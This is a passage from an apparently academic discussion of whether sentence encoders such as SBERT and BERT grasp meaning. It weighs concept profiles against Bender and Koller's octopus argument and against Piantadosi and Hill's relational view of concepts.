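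On this view, a concept profile is not evidence of understanding, because it connects text only with more text. For example, the profiles from the encoder with the swapped words look right for disease and volcanoes, but nothing in them determines which vectors are about diseases. The reader makes that connection because they know what "Viruses" means.

Anchors made from photographs would be more relevant. CLIP could score a sentence against pictures of dogs or volcanoes instead of their names, and a swap in the words would then show up as a mismatch. This would test one kind of link between words and how things look, though a limited one, since CLIP has difficulty matching colors and shapes between images and captions.

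Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning is the relation between language and what a speaker intends to communicate, and that a system can't learn it from the form of language alone. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus listens in on messages between two people on separate islands. It learns which replies usually follow which messages and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. When a bear attacks the other person and they ask how to build a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with objects.

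A profile could show that an encoder has learned the kind of patterns the octopus learns, but it would show little about a speaker's intent. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" may be asking for a window to be closed, but the sentence's top categories would probably be about temperature.

The argument applies less clearly to some sentence encoders than to models trained only on raw text. SBERT, for example, was trained on sentence pairs with labels such as "contradiction", chosen by people who understood the sentences. These labels may contain some information about meaning that the sentences alone do not, although they still don't connect the word "virus" with any actual virus.

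### Meaning as relations among concepts

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued instead that much of a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, and that words can be meaningful without referring to anything in the world. People understand "unicorn", for example, through its relations to horses, horns and stories. On their account, a model's architecture and training data can't settle whether it has such concepts, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

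A concept profile is direct evidence of that kind, because it measures how an encoder's vector for a text relates to its vectors for other concepts. The objection about swapped words is also much weaker, because if every vector keeps the same relations to the others, the encoder has the same structure of concepts, even if it uses different vectors for them.

The evidence is still narrow, because a concept's role includes more than similarity. Someone who understands "The vaccine causes the disease" can infer that vaccinating more people would make more of them ill, and knows that the negated sentence contradicts it. Cosine similarity can't show which statement follows from another, and encoders often missed even the small changes in AVA's statements.

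Generalization also matters on this view. A person who knows "orange", "blue", "square" and "triangle" can understand new combinations of them. A model that has to learn each combination separately has a weaker grasp of the concepts, even if a probe can detect the familiar combinations in its embeddings. Profiles of single texts would not reveal this weakness.

Denning and colleagues argue that many critics of language models test abilities that people's brains handle outside the language system, such as logical reasoning and linking words to experience. They chose to test roles, or who did what to whom, because working these out is closely tied to language. Failing such a test is therefore evidence that a model doesn't understand meaning, even for someone who doesn't think understanding requires a link to the world.

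Those failures may be limited to the embedding rather than the whole network. BERT's attention head tracked roles much better than its sentence vectors did, and CES receives only the vectors. A network could represent a sentence's claim internally and still produce an embedding that mostly reflects the topic, especially if it was trained to find texts on the same subject.
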